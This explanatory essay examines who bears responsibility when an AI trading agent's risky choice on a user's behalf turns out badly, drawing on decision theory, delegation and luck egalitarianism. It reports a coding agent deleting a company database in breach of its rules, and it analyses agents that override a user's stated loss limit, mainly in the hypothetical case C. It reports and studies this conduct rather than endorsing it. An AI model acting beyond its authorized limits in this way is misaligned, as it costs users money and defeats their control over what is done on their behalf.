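# Moral responsibility when an AI agent's risky choice on a user's behalf turns out badly

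## What it means for an AI agent to follow or override a user's risk tolerance

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user with little supervision, whereas an ordinary chatbot only supplies information. It may trade shares, buy goods or book travel. The results of these actions are usually uncertain, so somebody has to decide how much risk the agent may take with the user's money. Often the user does this in a sentence or two, and that instruction is the user's stated risk tolerance. If the agent then loses money, the user, the developer and the system have all contributed to the loss. Who should answer for it is a moral and legal question, and much of the disagreement depends on whether the agent followed the stated tolerance or overrode it.

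Ordinary investors now face the question. Since May 2026, Robinhood, an American broker with about 28 million customers, has let them connect outside AI assistants to their accounts, and about 150,000 had done so by October (Hammer, *Robinhood*, 2026). Customers approve each trade by default but can turn this step off.

In late 2025, Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Scranton, Pennsylvania, spent two and a half weeks teaching Claude, Anthropic's language model, how he thought about risk and the size of his bets. He wanted "a proxy for the way I think", according to a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026). Most of the trading took place in a simulated $100,000 account, but he also let the agent bet about $30 of real money on Kalshi, a market where people trade on the outcomes of events. He told it to research sports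 games and back the most likely result, and it did badly. It did better at predicting the price of Bitcoin, where it won about 60% of its trades, but it eventually lost the whole $30.

The sum is trivial, and nothing in the story suggests that the agent broke an instruction. The simulated account is more instructive, because there the model kept going back to large, stable companies and Nesler had to push it repeatedly into riskier trades that suited his risk tolerance. After this tuning, it returned about 7% in 30 days, against roughly 4.5% for the S&P 500 index, with falls of as much as 22% along the way. If the money had been real, a 22% fall would have come from risk that the user had insisted on against the model's default.

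### Expected value and risk attitude

An agent can win 60% of its trades and still lose everything, because a few large losses can outweigh many small wins. Comparing gambles therefore requires the size of each possible result as well as its probability. The expected value combines the two by multiplying each possible payoff *x* by its probability *p* and adding up the products.

$$EV = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

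Suppose an agent holds $10,000 of a user's money and has to choose between two options. Option R has a 60% chance of paying $14,000 and a 40% chance of paying $7,000. Option S has a 95% chance of paying $10,300 and a 5% chance of paying $9,000.

$$EV(R) = 0.6 \times 14{,}000 + 0.4 \times 7{,}000 = 11{,}200$$

$$EV(S) = 0.95 \times 10{,}300 + 0.05 \times 9{,}000 = 10{,}235$$

R's expected value is $965 higher than S's. But R has a 40% chance of losing the user $3,000, while S never costs the user more than $1,000.

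Expected value doesn't reflect that difference in spread. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research group Rethink Priorities with funding from OpenAI, illustrates this with two coin flips. In the first, heads wins 10 and tails loses 1, and in the second, heads wins 1,000,010 and tails loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, but almost nobody would be indifferent between them. People who agree about the odds and the payoffs can still choose differently because of their risk attitudes, the weight they give to possible losses against possible gains. A risk-neutral person goes by expected value and takes R, while a risk-averse person will give up some expected value for a better worst case and may take S.

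There are formal ways to write this down. One that Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with two payoffs, and treating dollars as a fair measure of what the user cares about, it comes to this:

$$REU = x_{low} + r(p)\,(x_{high} - x_{low})$$

The calculation starts with the worse payoff, which the user is sure to get at least, and adds the possible improvement multiplied by *r(p)*, a function of the probability *p* of the better payoff. If *r(p) = p*, the result is again the expected value. For a cautious person, *r(p)* is less than *p*. With *r(p) = p²*, for instance, R scores 9,520 and S scores about 10,173, so S now ranks first, although the payoffs and odds are the same.

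Some decision theorists argue that maximizing expected utility is the only rational policy. On that view, giving safety extra weight, beyond what the outcomes are worth to the person, would be a kind of error, and a very common one. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which 56 to 81% of participants, depending on the condition, made risk-averse choices and only 6 to 15% made risk-seeking ones.

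Real users give their agents rough instructions about risk rather than a function that describes their whole risk attitude. Suppose a bold user accepts losses of up to 40% for the highest expected return, and a cautious user forbids any risk of losing more than 10%. The bold user's instruction favors R, which can lose 30%, while the cautious user's instruction rules it out. The cautious user's instruction allows S, which can lose exactly 10%. Each instruction gives the agent a rule it can apply to R and S, but neither covers every choice. For example, the cautious user has not said how to choose between two options that both stay within the limit.

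### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two broad ways a developer can give an agent its risk attitude. The developer can build a proxy agent, which represents its user and copies the user's own attitude. The developer can also build an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude is fixed or tightly limited in advance, and the user exercises control by choosing which tool to use.

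The model for the tool is the menu of portfolios that a broker offers to everyday investors. A table from Charles Schwab compares a conservative, a moderate and an aggressive portfolio, with maximum losses of 14%, 32.3% and 44.4% in a hypothetical run from 1970 to 2014. None of the portfolios is all stocks or all bonds, because the experts who drew up the menu would not endorse one. A bold user willing to accept a loss of at most 40% would have to take the moderate portfolio, even though she could tolerate somewhat more risk, because the aggressive one exceeds her limit.

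Which design is better depends partly on why a person's risk attitude matters. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a fairly risk-averse client whose financial adviser has secretly made an extremely risky bet with her retirement savings. The bet pays off, and she ends up slightly richer than she would have been with safer investments. They set aside whether the adviser wronged her, which also depends on consent, and ask whether she has lost anything she values. If caution was only her strategy for getting money, it seems she hasn't. If she minds having her savings put at risk, whatever the outcome, then she has. The first view of caution fits the tool, whose developer looks for the strategy that works best, and the second fits the proxy.

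The philosopher Johanna Thoma distinguishes three rules for taking risks on another person's behalf. A deferential rule requires the actor to adopt that person's risk attitude as far as possible. A permissive rule lets the actor use any reasonable attitude, including the actor's own. The third kind of rule requires one particular attitude, whoever the person is. Buchak, for example, has argued for the most risk-averse reasonable attitude when the person's own is unknown. A proxy agent needs the deferential rule, while a tool can follow either of the others.

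Commercial products can fall between copying a user's risk attitudes completely and applying a single fixed attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven arrangements across this range, including copying with guardrails against unreasonable attitudes and defaults that the user can partly adjust. Nesler wanted a proxy, but at least at first he had something like an adjustable default.

An agent's design also affects what counts as an override. Suppose a developer sells a trading tool that never takes an option with a possible loss above 15%, and tells buyers so. If a bold user buys it anyway and it declines R, she got the product she was offered, and it would be odd to complain that the agent defied her. The complaint makes sense if the agent accepts her instruction, leads her to expect that it will follow it, and then does something else. Overriding the user is harder to excuse in a proxy,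 because its whole purpose is to copy her.

### Obeying, overriding and getting it wrong

An agent overrides its user's risk tolerance when it could choose an option within the stated tolerance but chooses one outside it. It can override towards risk, by taking more than the user allowed, or towards caution, by taking less than the user asked for. An override towards caution is paternalistic when the agent's design or reasoning aims at the user's own good and the user has not consented.

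Two users and two options give four cases.

| Case | Instruction | Option taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bold: accept losses of up to 40% for the highest expected return | R | $7,000 |
| B | Cautious: no risk of losing more than 10% | S | $9,000 |
| C | Cautious: no risk of losing more than 10% | R | $7,000, or $14,000 in the lucky version |
| D | Bold: accept losses of up to 40% for the highest expected return | S | R would have paid $14,000 |

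In A and B, the agent follows the user's risk tolerance. In C, it overrides the cautious user by taking more risk, and in D, it overrides the bold user by taking less.

A and the unlucky version of C are the same gamble, with the same odds and the same $3,000 loss. Only the instruction differs, so if the two losses deserve different verdicts, the instruction must be the reason. B is a smaller loss that had a one-in-twenty chance of happening, and it came from the option that followed from the cautious user's rule.

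In D, S will most likely pay $10,300, which leaves the bold user with a small profit but reason to complain about the other $3,700. S can lose only 10%, well within her 40% loss limit, but it goes against her wish for the highest expected return. If she had given only the loss limit, the agent could have chosen S without overriding anything she said.

Judged ex ante, by what was known when the agent chose, both versions of C are the same breach, because each carried a 40% chance of a loss that the user had forbidden. They differ ex post, once the result is known, since the user loses $3,000 in the unlucky version and gains $4,000 in the lucky one. Philosophers call the question of whether that difference should affect anyone's blame the problem of moral luck.

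Many losses by AI agents fall outside these four cases because the agent made no choice about risk. An OpenAI employee set up a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde with $50,000 and the instruction to "make no mistakes". Days later, on February 22, 2026, the bot was supposed to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but sent its entire holdings, worth about a quarter of a million dollars by its own account. The story appears in *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake*, a review by the comparison site Finder that Boston 25 News published. The transfer was an error in carrying out an order, so no risk tolerance, bold or cautious, would have covered it.

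A breach of a standing limit is closer to case C. The accountancy body ICAEW describes how a coding agent at PocketOS, a company that makes car rental software, deleted a company database in nine seconds while the founder was watching. The agent's operating rules barred destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. When the founder asked why it had deleted the database, the agent quoted the rule and listed its violation of it. The deletion is not in doubt, but a language model's account of why it did something is weak evidence about the cause. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, raised a similar worry about money in its 2026 oversight report, warning of agents that may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The actual and intended scope can differ, because a user may authorize more than she means to.

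### Senses of responsibility

People who disagree about who is responsible for a loss sometimes mean different things by "responsible". In the weakest sense, it means only having helped to cause the loss. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a driver who has a seizure and crashes into a bank, which allows someone else to rob it. The driver helped to cause the robbery but is not to blame for it. In cases A to D, the user, the developer and the agent all helped to cause the result, so causation alone does not determine how to divide responsibility among them.

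Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, distinguished three richer senses of responsibility. He later developed them in a book, which Talbert reviewed in *Responsibility from the Margins* (2016). An action is attributable to a person when it shows her character, meaning what she cares about and is committed to, and the fitting responses are kinds of admiration or disdain. She is answerable for it when it reflects her judgment about reasons, so that it makes sense to ask why she chose it over an alternative, and the fitting responses are approval and disapproval. She is accountable for it when it shows how much regard she had for other people, and the fitting responses are gratitude and anger.

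A human adviser who gambles away a client's savings might be responsible in all three senses, because the gamble could show a reckless character, poor judgment of the odds and indifference to the client. But another adviser might care a great deal about the client and misjudge the market. The client can ask that adviser for an explanation and find it poor, but has no good reason to resent the adviser.

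Clatterbuck and colleagues treat causation and Shoemaker's three senses of responsibility as levels of increasingly sophisticated involvement. A child who helps with a bank robbery, thinking it is a game, has reached attributability. A child who knows the point is to get money, but doesn't grasp why stealing is wrong, has reached answerability, and the adult who planned the robbery is accountable. The later version of Shoemaker's theory does not quite fit this ordering. As Talbert explains, Shoemaker thinks that some adults with mild intellectual disabilities can be accountable because they can feel what they have done to someone, even when it is not entirely fitting to criticize their moral judgment. If he is right, accountability does not guarantee answerability, and each has to be assessed separately.

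Smith (2012), in a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, thinks answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On this view, being responsible for something means being open, in principle, to a demand to justify it. Smith treats what Shoemaker calls accountability as answerability for breaking an obligation to somebody. But even on Smith's account, a person may owe an explanation and have a good one, so being answerable is different from being at fault. That distinction is enough to sort out the four cases without settling the dispute.

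Blameworthiness also requires the fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share for holding someone morally responsible: a causal link to the outcome with some control over it, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. The cautious user in case C helped cause the loss by putting the money into the account. If nobody warned her that the agent might ignore her limit, she does not meet the knowledge condition.

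If the developer in case C knew that the agent sometimes ignored loss limits and released it anyway, the developer showed little regard for users, and anger seems apt. A developer who tested the agent carefully but missed a rare failure still owes the user an explanation, but may have done nothing that warrants resentment. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubted in 2024 that the AI systems then on the horizon were responsible in more than the causal sense. If the careful developer is not at fault and the agent cannot be, perhaps nobody is to blame for a breach that plainly should not have happened, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

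Legal liability is also a separate matter. To be liable is to be bound, usually by law or contract, to bear or repair a loss, and a contract can assign that burden before anyone has done anything wrong. Finder read the public disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. At Robinhood, the customer assumes all risk for trades that an agent executes. Webull accepts no liability for losses from automated or AI-directed decisions. Terms this broad treat the cautious user in C, whose agent took a gamble she had forbidden, the same as the bold user in A, who had asked for one.

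Courts can assign liability differently from the way terms of service do. Clatterbuck and colleagues recount how a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a refund that its chatbot had promised a customer against company policy, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. They add that the airline would probably have avoided liability if it had included a disclaimer about the chatbot's accuracy. Such a disclaimer would have shifted the loss to the customer without making the airline any more careful. Similarly, a clause in a broker's terms may leave the cautious user in case C to bear the $3,000 loss herself, but she can still reasonably ask why the agent took R.

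## The view that the user who set the risk owns the loss

If option R had paid $14,000 in case A, the bold user would have kept the $4,000 profit, and few people would think the developer deserved a share. It seems only fair for her to bear the $3,000 loss too, since it was her money and she had told the agent how much it could lose. On this view, she took the risk herself and just used the agent to do it.

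An obvious objection is that the user never chose R. She may not have heard of it until after the agent bought it. Anyone who thinks she owns the loss has to explain how she can be responsible for a choice the agent made for her.

### Responsibility through delegation

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021), the philosopher Zoë Porter treats the use of an autonomous system as delegation. A washing machine replaces human labor, but people still make all the decisions. An autonomous system takes over a task that would have required human decisions, and its instructions leave many details open. Porter counts this as delegation even if the system understands nothing. She draws on the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who contrasts using tools and machines to cook with having someone cook for you.

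Porter thinks giving up control is part of delegating. A boss who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting, for example, no longer controls the choice of room. The user therefore can't escape responsibility just by pointing out that she didn't control the trade, because she knowingly gave up that control. Philosophers make a similar argument about drunk drivers, who may have little control at the moment of the crash but are responsible because of what they decided earlier. Porter extends this idea, known as tracing, to decisions a person carries out through a proxy.

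Porter argues that the consequences of delegating to a proxy are as attributable to the person who delegates (the "principal") as if she had acted personally, whether or not she foresaw them. Porter's reason is that the principal both sets events in motion and authorizes the proxy to take her place. Setting events in motion would not be enough by itself. Someone who organizes a cricket match, for example, is not responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious.

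Porter uses "attributable" differently from Shoemaker. She means that it is fair to appraise the user morally and to demand justification from them, which is close to saying the user is answerable. She does not mean that the loss shows the user's character. Whether the user is also blameworthy depends on how good their decision to delegate was.

The system also has principals other than the user. Developers set its goals and limits and test it, and in some fields regulators approve it. Porter describes the system as the user's proxy in carrying out the task, but mainly the developer's proxy in how it reasons. Her argument therefore gives the user some of the responsibility but never all of it.

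In cases A and B, the user delegated the trading to the agent and authorized the kind of option it took. She is answerable for the result, but she can justify her part in it because both instructions were reasonable to give about her own money.

Porter's standard for blame is much stricter than this suggests. Even a careful principal is blameworthy if her purpose in delegating doesn't justify the risk. In one of Porter's examples, a woman's self-driving car injures a child on the way to the supermarket, and the woman is partly to blame if she only made the trip to enjoy her new car. But this test is about risks to other people, so a bold investor who just wants to get richer doesn't necessarily fail it. Porter quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks it makes a moral difference whether a person seeking a fortune risks her own life or somebody else's. Unless other people depend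 on the money, the user in A has exposed nobody else to the risk, so she isn't to blame. That doesn't yet explain why she should bear the loss.

### Chosen gambles and consent

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of luck in his theory of equality, which was meant to determine whose losses a fair society should make up for. Option luck comes from taking a particular risk that a person should have foreseen and could have refused, such as buying shares that then fall. Brute luck comes from risks that are not deliberate gambles in that sense, such as being hit by a meteorite. Dworkin thought that only bad brute luck gives people a claim to compensation in the name of equality, because people who gamble have accepted the chance of losing in exchange for the chance to win.

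Case A is a clear example of option luck because the bold user anticipated losses of up to 40% and could have set a lower limit. Case B also fits because the cautious user allowed losses of up to 10%. It doesn't matter that neither user picked the trade. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) separates responsibility based on control from responsibility based on choice. In its example, an ordinary investor doesn't control whether the company makes a profit, but she would have had no gain or loss if she hadn't chosen to invest.

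Society could instead tax everyone who takes a certain kind of risk and use the money to compensate those who are unlucky. According to *Egalitarianism, option luck*, this is not unreasonable for smokers or mountaineers, but it would effectively ban small bets. Dworkin argued that nobody would gamble if winners had to share with losers.

That argument is less convincing for investments than for lotteries. If 10,000 bold users each took R and the results were independent, about 6,000 would end up with $14,000 and 4,000 with $7,000. By pooling the results, they could each have about $11,200 with almost no risk, which many investors would like. In practice, agents that buy similar assets will often lose at the same time, so a pool would offer much less protection. Even if a good pool existed, a user who had turned it down would have no obvious claim on the winners.

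Critics also find views like Dworkin's too unforgiving. They argue that people often have a moral right to help even when their own choices led to their bad luck, as Kuppler and colleagues report. If the bold user has lost her rent money, perhaps she has a claim on the community for help with the rent, but that wouldn't show that the developer owes her $3,000.

Consent affects which complaints the user can make against particular people. Exposing someone's savings to a 40% chance of losing $3,000 would normally wrong them, but the bold user consented to it. Similarly, if a patient agrees to an operation with a known risk of complications and one occurs, she can't complain merely that the surgeon took the risk, but she can complain if the surgeon was careless. The user's consent likewise covers R turning out badly, but not a developer's careless error that made R look safer than it was.

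### The gamble the user turned down

These arguments are much weaker in case C, where the agent took R against the cautious user's instruction. Knight, in *An Argument for All-Luck Egalitarianism*, sums up option luck as the result of risks that a person can decline. The cautious user declined R and the agent took it anyway, so from her side the loss looks like brute luck. She also did not consent to it, since her instruction was a refusal.

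The delegation argument fails only in part. The user did hand over the trading, and Porter's principle, as worded, covers all the consequences of what a proxy does, including errors and unexpected behavior. But authorization was a large part of the reason for holding principals responsible, and this user authorized only trades within her limit. She may still have to answer for using the agent, but she can point out that she set a clear limit and had been led to expect the agent to keep to it.

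Porter concludes that human proxies who deliberately act outside their mandate share responsibility with their principals. She doesn't think today's autonomous systems can bear such a share. That leaves the responsibility with the human principals, and it was the developer's job to make the agent respect its limits.

A defender of the user's responsibility could reply that the cautious user still took a gamble, namely the gamble of using an agent at all. Everyone knows that software makes mistakes, and she could have traded for herself. How good this reply is depends on what she knew. Suppose the developer had told her that the agent breaks loss limits in 2% of trades and that, when it does, it takes an option like R. Her chance of losing $3,000 in this way on a single trade would then be

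$$0.02 \times 0.4 = 0.008$$

or 0.8%. If she went ahead, she accepted that risk, although it is hard to reconcile with an instruction that allowed no risk of such a loss. If the developer told her nothing, a vague awareness that software fails is not enough. A diner who knows that kitchens make mistakes hasn't agreed to food poisoning.

In Dworkin's theory, people convert brute luck into option luck when they choose to insure themselves, according to *Dworkin on equality*, a set of course notes from Pomona College. Turning down insurance is also a choice, so if the cautious user could have bought cheap cover against unauthorized trades and decided not to, she is partly responsible for the size of her uninsured loss. But whoever should have prevented the breach is still at fault for it, just as a thief is still at fault for stealing an uninsured bicycle.

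### What consent to the risk requires

The user's consent can count for this much only if she knows roughly what the odds are. Even in case A, "accept losses of up to 40%" gives the size of the loss but not its probability. R has a 40% chance of losing $3,000. If the bold user thought a loss of that size would be rare, she agreed to something safer than R. Nobody can tell her the exact odds of a real trade, but the developer can show her the agent's estimates, how often they have been wrong, and how often the agent has broken its limits. If the developer withholds those figures, her consent counts for less.

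She also needs a real alternative. Kuppler and colleagues classify a gamble as brute luck when the person had no reasonable alternative to accepting it. Most retail investors have several, such as buying an index fund or making their own trades, so the bold user's decision to use an agent was probably free enough. It is less clear that she freely accepted the contract. All five platforms in Finder's review put the risk on the customer, so she may not have been able to find an agent on better terms. In that case, her only alternative to accepting the clause was to go without an agent.

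Finally, she must be able to stop the agent. Agreeing to let it trade on Monday doesn't commit her to the same risk on Friday if she has changed her mind. The European Union's AI Act includes a similar idea. Its list of abilities for people overseeing high-risk AI systems includes halting the system with a "stop" button or something similar (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*). But a button is not much use against a fast agent. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds. For trading, a delay on large orders or a cap on daily losses would probably give the user more control than a button.

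### What the user still has to supervise

Delegating a task changes the user's duties but doesn't end them. Baum and colleagues argue that approving every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, while an occasional look at the overall pattern can come too late to prevent harm. Their example is a secretary agent that turns down meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is sensible, but over a week the agent turns away a disproportionate number of students who need supervision.

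They therefore expect the user to do most of her work before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, she should set out what the agent is for, what it may not do, what else it should take into account and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards, she should check what it did against those instructions and revise them. The cautious user might explain that the money is for a deposit on an apartment next year and require the agent to ask before any trade above $2,000.

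Her 10% limit shows why both steps matter. If the agent applies the limit to each trade separately, five trades in a row that each lose 10% of what is left would reduce $10,000 to about $5,905 without breaking it. She may have meant 10% of the whole account. If she could easily have said so and never checked the account between trades, Baum and colleagues would attribute much of the failure to her.

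Baum and colleagues treat case C differently. When the user has set reasonable limits and reviewed the agent's work conscientiously, but the agent doesn't comply, they think the provider has to answer for the failure and the user may have to as well. They defend what they call strict moral answerability, which means that a person can owe an account of a harm even though she did nothing wrong, because it was her role to guard against that kind of harm and she had an earlier chance to take precautions. The user and the provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm, since Baum and colleagues don't think responsibility is a fixed quantity to divide up.

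Strict answerability is plausible for the secretary agent. A student who couldn't get a meeting can reasonably ask her supervisor for an explanation, even if the supervisor set up the agent with care. What strict answerability adds is much less clear when users lose only their own money. Baum and colleagues base the duty to answer on harms that people's activities impose on others, and they say the right to demand an answer belongs to those whose interests were at stake, which in case C means the user herself.

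How well she supervises the agent still affects how strongly she can complain to the developer. Suppose the agent breaks her limit on Monday and sends her an alert, then does the same on each of the next three days while she ignores the alerts. She has a strong complaint about Monday's loss and a weaker one about Thursday's, because by then she could have stopped it. But we can expect only so much checking from her. Baum and colleagues admit that their routine is demanding and that people without good tools will fail at it in practice. If the only record of the agent's trades is a log she can't understand, it would be unfair to call her careless for missing something in it.

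### What providers' terms assign to the user

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make similar duties contractual. Users decide what access, authority and instructions to give its agentic features, and are responsible for "actions they [the features] take and content they share on your behalf". Users must set clear instructions and appropriate limits, and review what the agent does. If the agent buys something, the user is responsible for the transaction and must promptly report any error to the bank or payment provider. OpenAI offers its financial plugins for information only, and users are responsible for decisions they make using them. These rules don't apply in the same form everywhere, since OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) refer residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK to a separate agreement.

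Like the trading platforms' terms, OpenAI's leave the user with the losses, and they also list the supervision OpenAI expects. The list is close to what Baum and colleagues ask of users, but they hold the provider answerable too when an agent fails to comply with a reasonable limit. OpenAI's section on agents makes no exception for that case, so under its general rule the user is responsible for the agent's transactions in both A and C.

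A clause like this can change some of the moral facts. A user who agrees to monitor her account has taken on a duty, much as she would by making a promise, provided she had a fair chance to know what she was agreeing to. If she then never looks at the account, she has neglected that duty. A contract can also fairly set in advance who pays when nobody is at fault.

But a contract doesn't remove the developer's own fault. Porter agrees with Di Nucci that it makes no sense to delegate moral responsibility to a proxy, because responsibility is something people have or deserve and cannot transfer. The same reasoning applies to a developer and its customer. If the developer knew that its agent often ignored loss limits and sold it anyway, the customer's signature doesn't make that decision any less reckless. The contract may still determine who is liable, which Baum and colleagues treat as a separate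 question from who must answer for the harm.

Telling users about a risk can do more to shift moral responsibility than making them accept liability for it. The cautious user can't learn from "You are responsible for your agent's transactions" how likely the agent is to ignore her. If she were told that it breaks its loss limit in about 2% of trades, she could decide whether to use it. If she then went ahead, she would have a much weaker moral complaint in case C, even if the contract required the developer to refund her $3,000.

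## The view that the developer answers for the risks the agent takes

The main reason for thinking that the developer should answer for the risks an agent takes is that the developer can discover those risks and act on them. Suppose a trading agent breaks its user's loss limit in 2% of trades. No one can warn the user until someone discovers this, and she can't discover it from her account alone. The developer can, by running the agent thousands of times, and if the rate is too high, it can change the agent or keep it off the market. This reason applies even to trades that none of the developer's employees saw.

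Clatterbuck and colleagues defend a moderate version of this view. They argue that an agent usually acts together with people, including whoever designs and supervises it. The user keeps a share of the responsibility, but these other people may be responsible too.

### Acting together with an agent

The argument builds on Sven Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), in which he imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The robbery was the adult's idea, but the child carries the gun and does most of the work while the adult watches, ready to give orders if necessary. We would hold the adult responsible, because the adult started the robbery, supervises it and is the only fully responsible moral agent of the two.

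Like the child, an automated car can pursue a goal and follow rules, but it can't defend its conduct or respond to criticism. It also works towards goals that other people have set. In Nyholm's example, a child playing with her toys while her parents keep an eye on her is engaged in her own activity. But if a parent tells her to rake leaves and checks the result, she and the parent are doing the gardening together. A trading agent is like the child raking leaves, because someone else supplies its money and its reason to trade.

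The conclusion doesn't depend much on whether software can collaborate, which one could doubt because collaborators normally share intentions. Even if the agent is only an instrument, its makers and users have to answer for how they make and use it.

It is harder to say which people are responsible. Nyholm starts from two crashes in 2016. In February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google admitted some responsibility. In May, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the car. The company expressed sympathy but stressed that the customer is "always in control and responsible".

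Nyholm's simplified versions of the two cases support both responses. If the person in the car supervises the driving and would take over when needed, that person is the one responsible. If the makers monitor the car and keep updating it until it drives as they think it should, the makers are mainly responsible.

This contrast depends on stipulating who had which role. The real Tesla also promised to improve its sensors, so its engineers were supervising the car in much the same sense as Google's. The statement that the driver was always in control describes the job Tesla gave him, but it doesn't show that a person could do that job well.

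Nyholm suggests asking who can start or stop the system, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands how it works, though he doesn't claim to settle how much responsibility each person has. The user of a trading agent can usually stop it, and in case A the agent follows her preferences about losses. The developer understands the agent better and can observe it across many accounts. There may also be several developers. A Robinhood customer can connect an assistant from another company, so one firm shapes the agent's reasoning and another carries out its orders.

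Nyholm says that with a privately owned car, the traveler sets the end and the company determines the means. A stated risk tolerance complicates this division because the user is also restricting the means. The agent stays within that restriction in case A but not in case C, and it was the developer's job to make sure it did.

### Recklessness and negligence

Even if the developer is answerable for case C, it may not be at fault. Two common kinds of fault are recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and negligence, which is failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. In the example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, someone who knows her brakes are bad and drives anyway is reckless, and someone who drives without ever having checked them is negligent.

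A developer who releases a trading agent without testing whether it respects loss limits is negligent in this sense. Clatterbuck and colleagues think developers must test extensively because autonomous systems are less predictable than other products. They want developers to try different levels of risk sensitivity, see what the agent does in different scenarios, and record its results over short and long periods.

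Testing can turn a possible charge of negligence into one of recklessness, because a developer that has measured a 2% breach rate can no longer plead ignorance. Whether releasing the agent is then reckless depends on how large the losses are, how hard they would be to prevent and whether the developer can make up for them. Recklessness has no exact threshold. Driving 30 mph over the speed limit is clearly reckless, for example, while driving 15 over is debatable. But if a simple check outside the model could block any order that exceeds the user's limit, leaving it out would be hard to justify.

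Choosing an agent's risk attitude can also be reckless, even if the agent carries it out perfectly. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial assistant that puts all of a client's money into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrencies. The client would almost certainly lose everything, but would have a tiny chance of making billions. They ask whether a responsible developer could offer such an assistant at all, and admit that refusing would be paternalistic. Making this assistant the default seems much worse than selling it, with the odds displayed, to an adult who asks for it and can afford the loss.

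Users should also be able to see an agent's test results. For AI travel agents with different risk profiles, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest publishing the percentage of flights missed, the average time spent in airports and the spread of expenses. They model this on the American rules for workplace retirement plans, which require providers to show returns over one, five and ten years next to those of a market index.

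Such records are more useful for off-the-shelf tools than for proxies. A user can learn little about what her proxy will earn from the average return of 10,000 proxies with different risk attitudes, but their developer can still count how often they disobeyed.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also explain why a user might feel betrayed as well as disappointed. Immanuel Kant's daily routine was rumored to be so regular that people could set their clocks by it. If he changed it without knowing that anyone relied on him, a neighbor who was late as a result could be annoyed but could hardly feel betrayed. When a scheduling app fails, users can reasonably feel betrayed by the company, because it knew they would rely on the app and invited them to. The developer in case C is in the same position if it accepted the cautious user's limit and led her to count on it.

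### Seven degrees of developer influence

The developer's share of responsibility also depends on how much control the developer has over the agent's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven arrangements, from least to most developer control. The last column of the table applies their argument to a trading agent.

| Arrangement | How the agent gets its risk attitude | What the developer answers for |
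|---|---|---|
| Pure deference | It copies the user's attitude, whatever that is | Copying accurately, and helping reckless users act on their attitudes |
| Deference with guardrails | It copies the user's attitude unless the developer considers it unreasonable | Accurate copying and the position of the guardrails |
| Partially calibrated defaults | It starts from a default and moves part of the way towards the user | The default, and how far the user can move it |
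| Demographic calibration | It uses an attitude common in the user's group | Assuming that the user resembles the group |
| Menu of fixed profiles | The user picks one of several agents | The range on offer and the accuracy of the descriptions |
| Fixed profiles for each domain | The developer varies the attitude with the stakes and the kind of task | Each setting, and applying the right one |
| One fixed profile | Everyone gets the same attitude everywhere | The whole attitude and its fit with the advertised uses |

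The developer's control increases down the table, but the user's control doesn't fall steadily. Suppose demographic calibration gives a cautious 25-year-old an agent that takes R because most people her age are bold. She never chose that attitude to risk and may not know the agent has it. With a menu, the developer designs every option, but she can choose the conservative one. So the developer has more to answer for under demographic calibration than under a well-labeled menu, even though the menu is further down the table. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that users who make an informed choice of risk profile take some responsibility for the risk.

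Pure deference does not remove the developer's responsibility either. If agents become very accurate copies of their users, the law might treat them as the users' proxies and hold developers less liable. Clatterbuck and colleagues think the moral responsibility would remain, because the developer has still built something that helps people take harmful risks more effectively. That charge is serious when other people could get hurt, but weaker in case A, where the bold user is risking her own $3,000.

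At the other end, a developer that offers only a single fixed risk profile is responsible for the agent's whole attitude to risk, but a loss isn't necessarily the developer's fault. If the developer sells one conservative agent, describes it accurately and tells users that S can lose 10%, it has a good defence if a user loses $1,000 on S.

### One account and a thousand accounts

Unlike any one user's decision about risk, a developer's applies to many accounts at once. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Johanna Thoma (2022) describes the "moral proxy problem": it is often unclear which human beings an artificial agent is choosing for. It might be choosing for a "low-level" agent, such as the individual user, or for a "high-level" agent, such as a designer or regulator, who can control the choices of many artificial agents.

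The two perspectives can lead to different choices. In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue center can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. A human coordinator who faces this choice once might reasonably prefer the certain rescue. But a designer who must settle 100 independent choices like this in advance can expect to save 150 people by always gambling, compared with 100 by always playing safe. The chance that gambling saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. Thoma concludes that a designer who considers the total should make the system risk-neutral.

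The same reasoning applies to options R and S. Suppose 1,000 users' agents each take R once and the results are independent. Each user has a 40% chance of losing $3,000. Nobody can tell which users will lose, but it is much easier to predict how many will.

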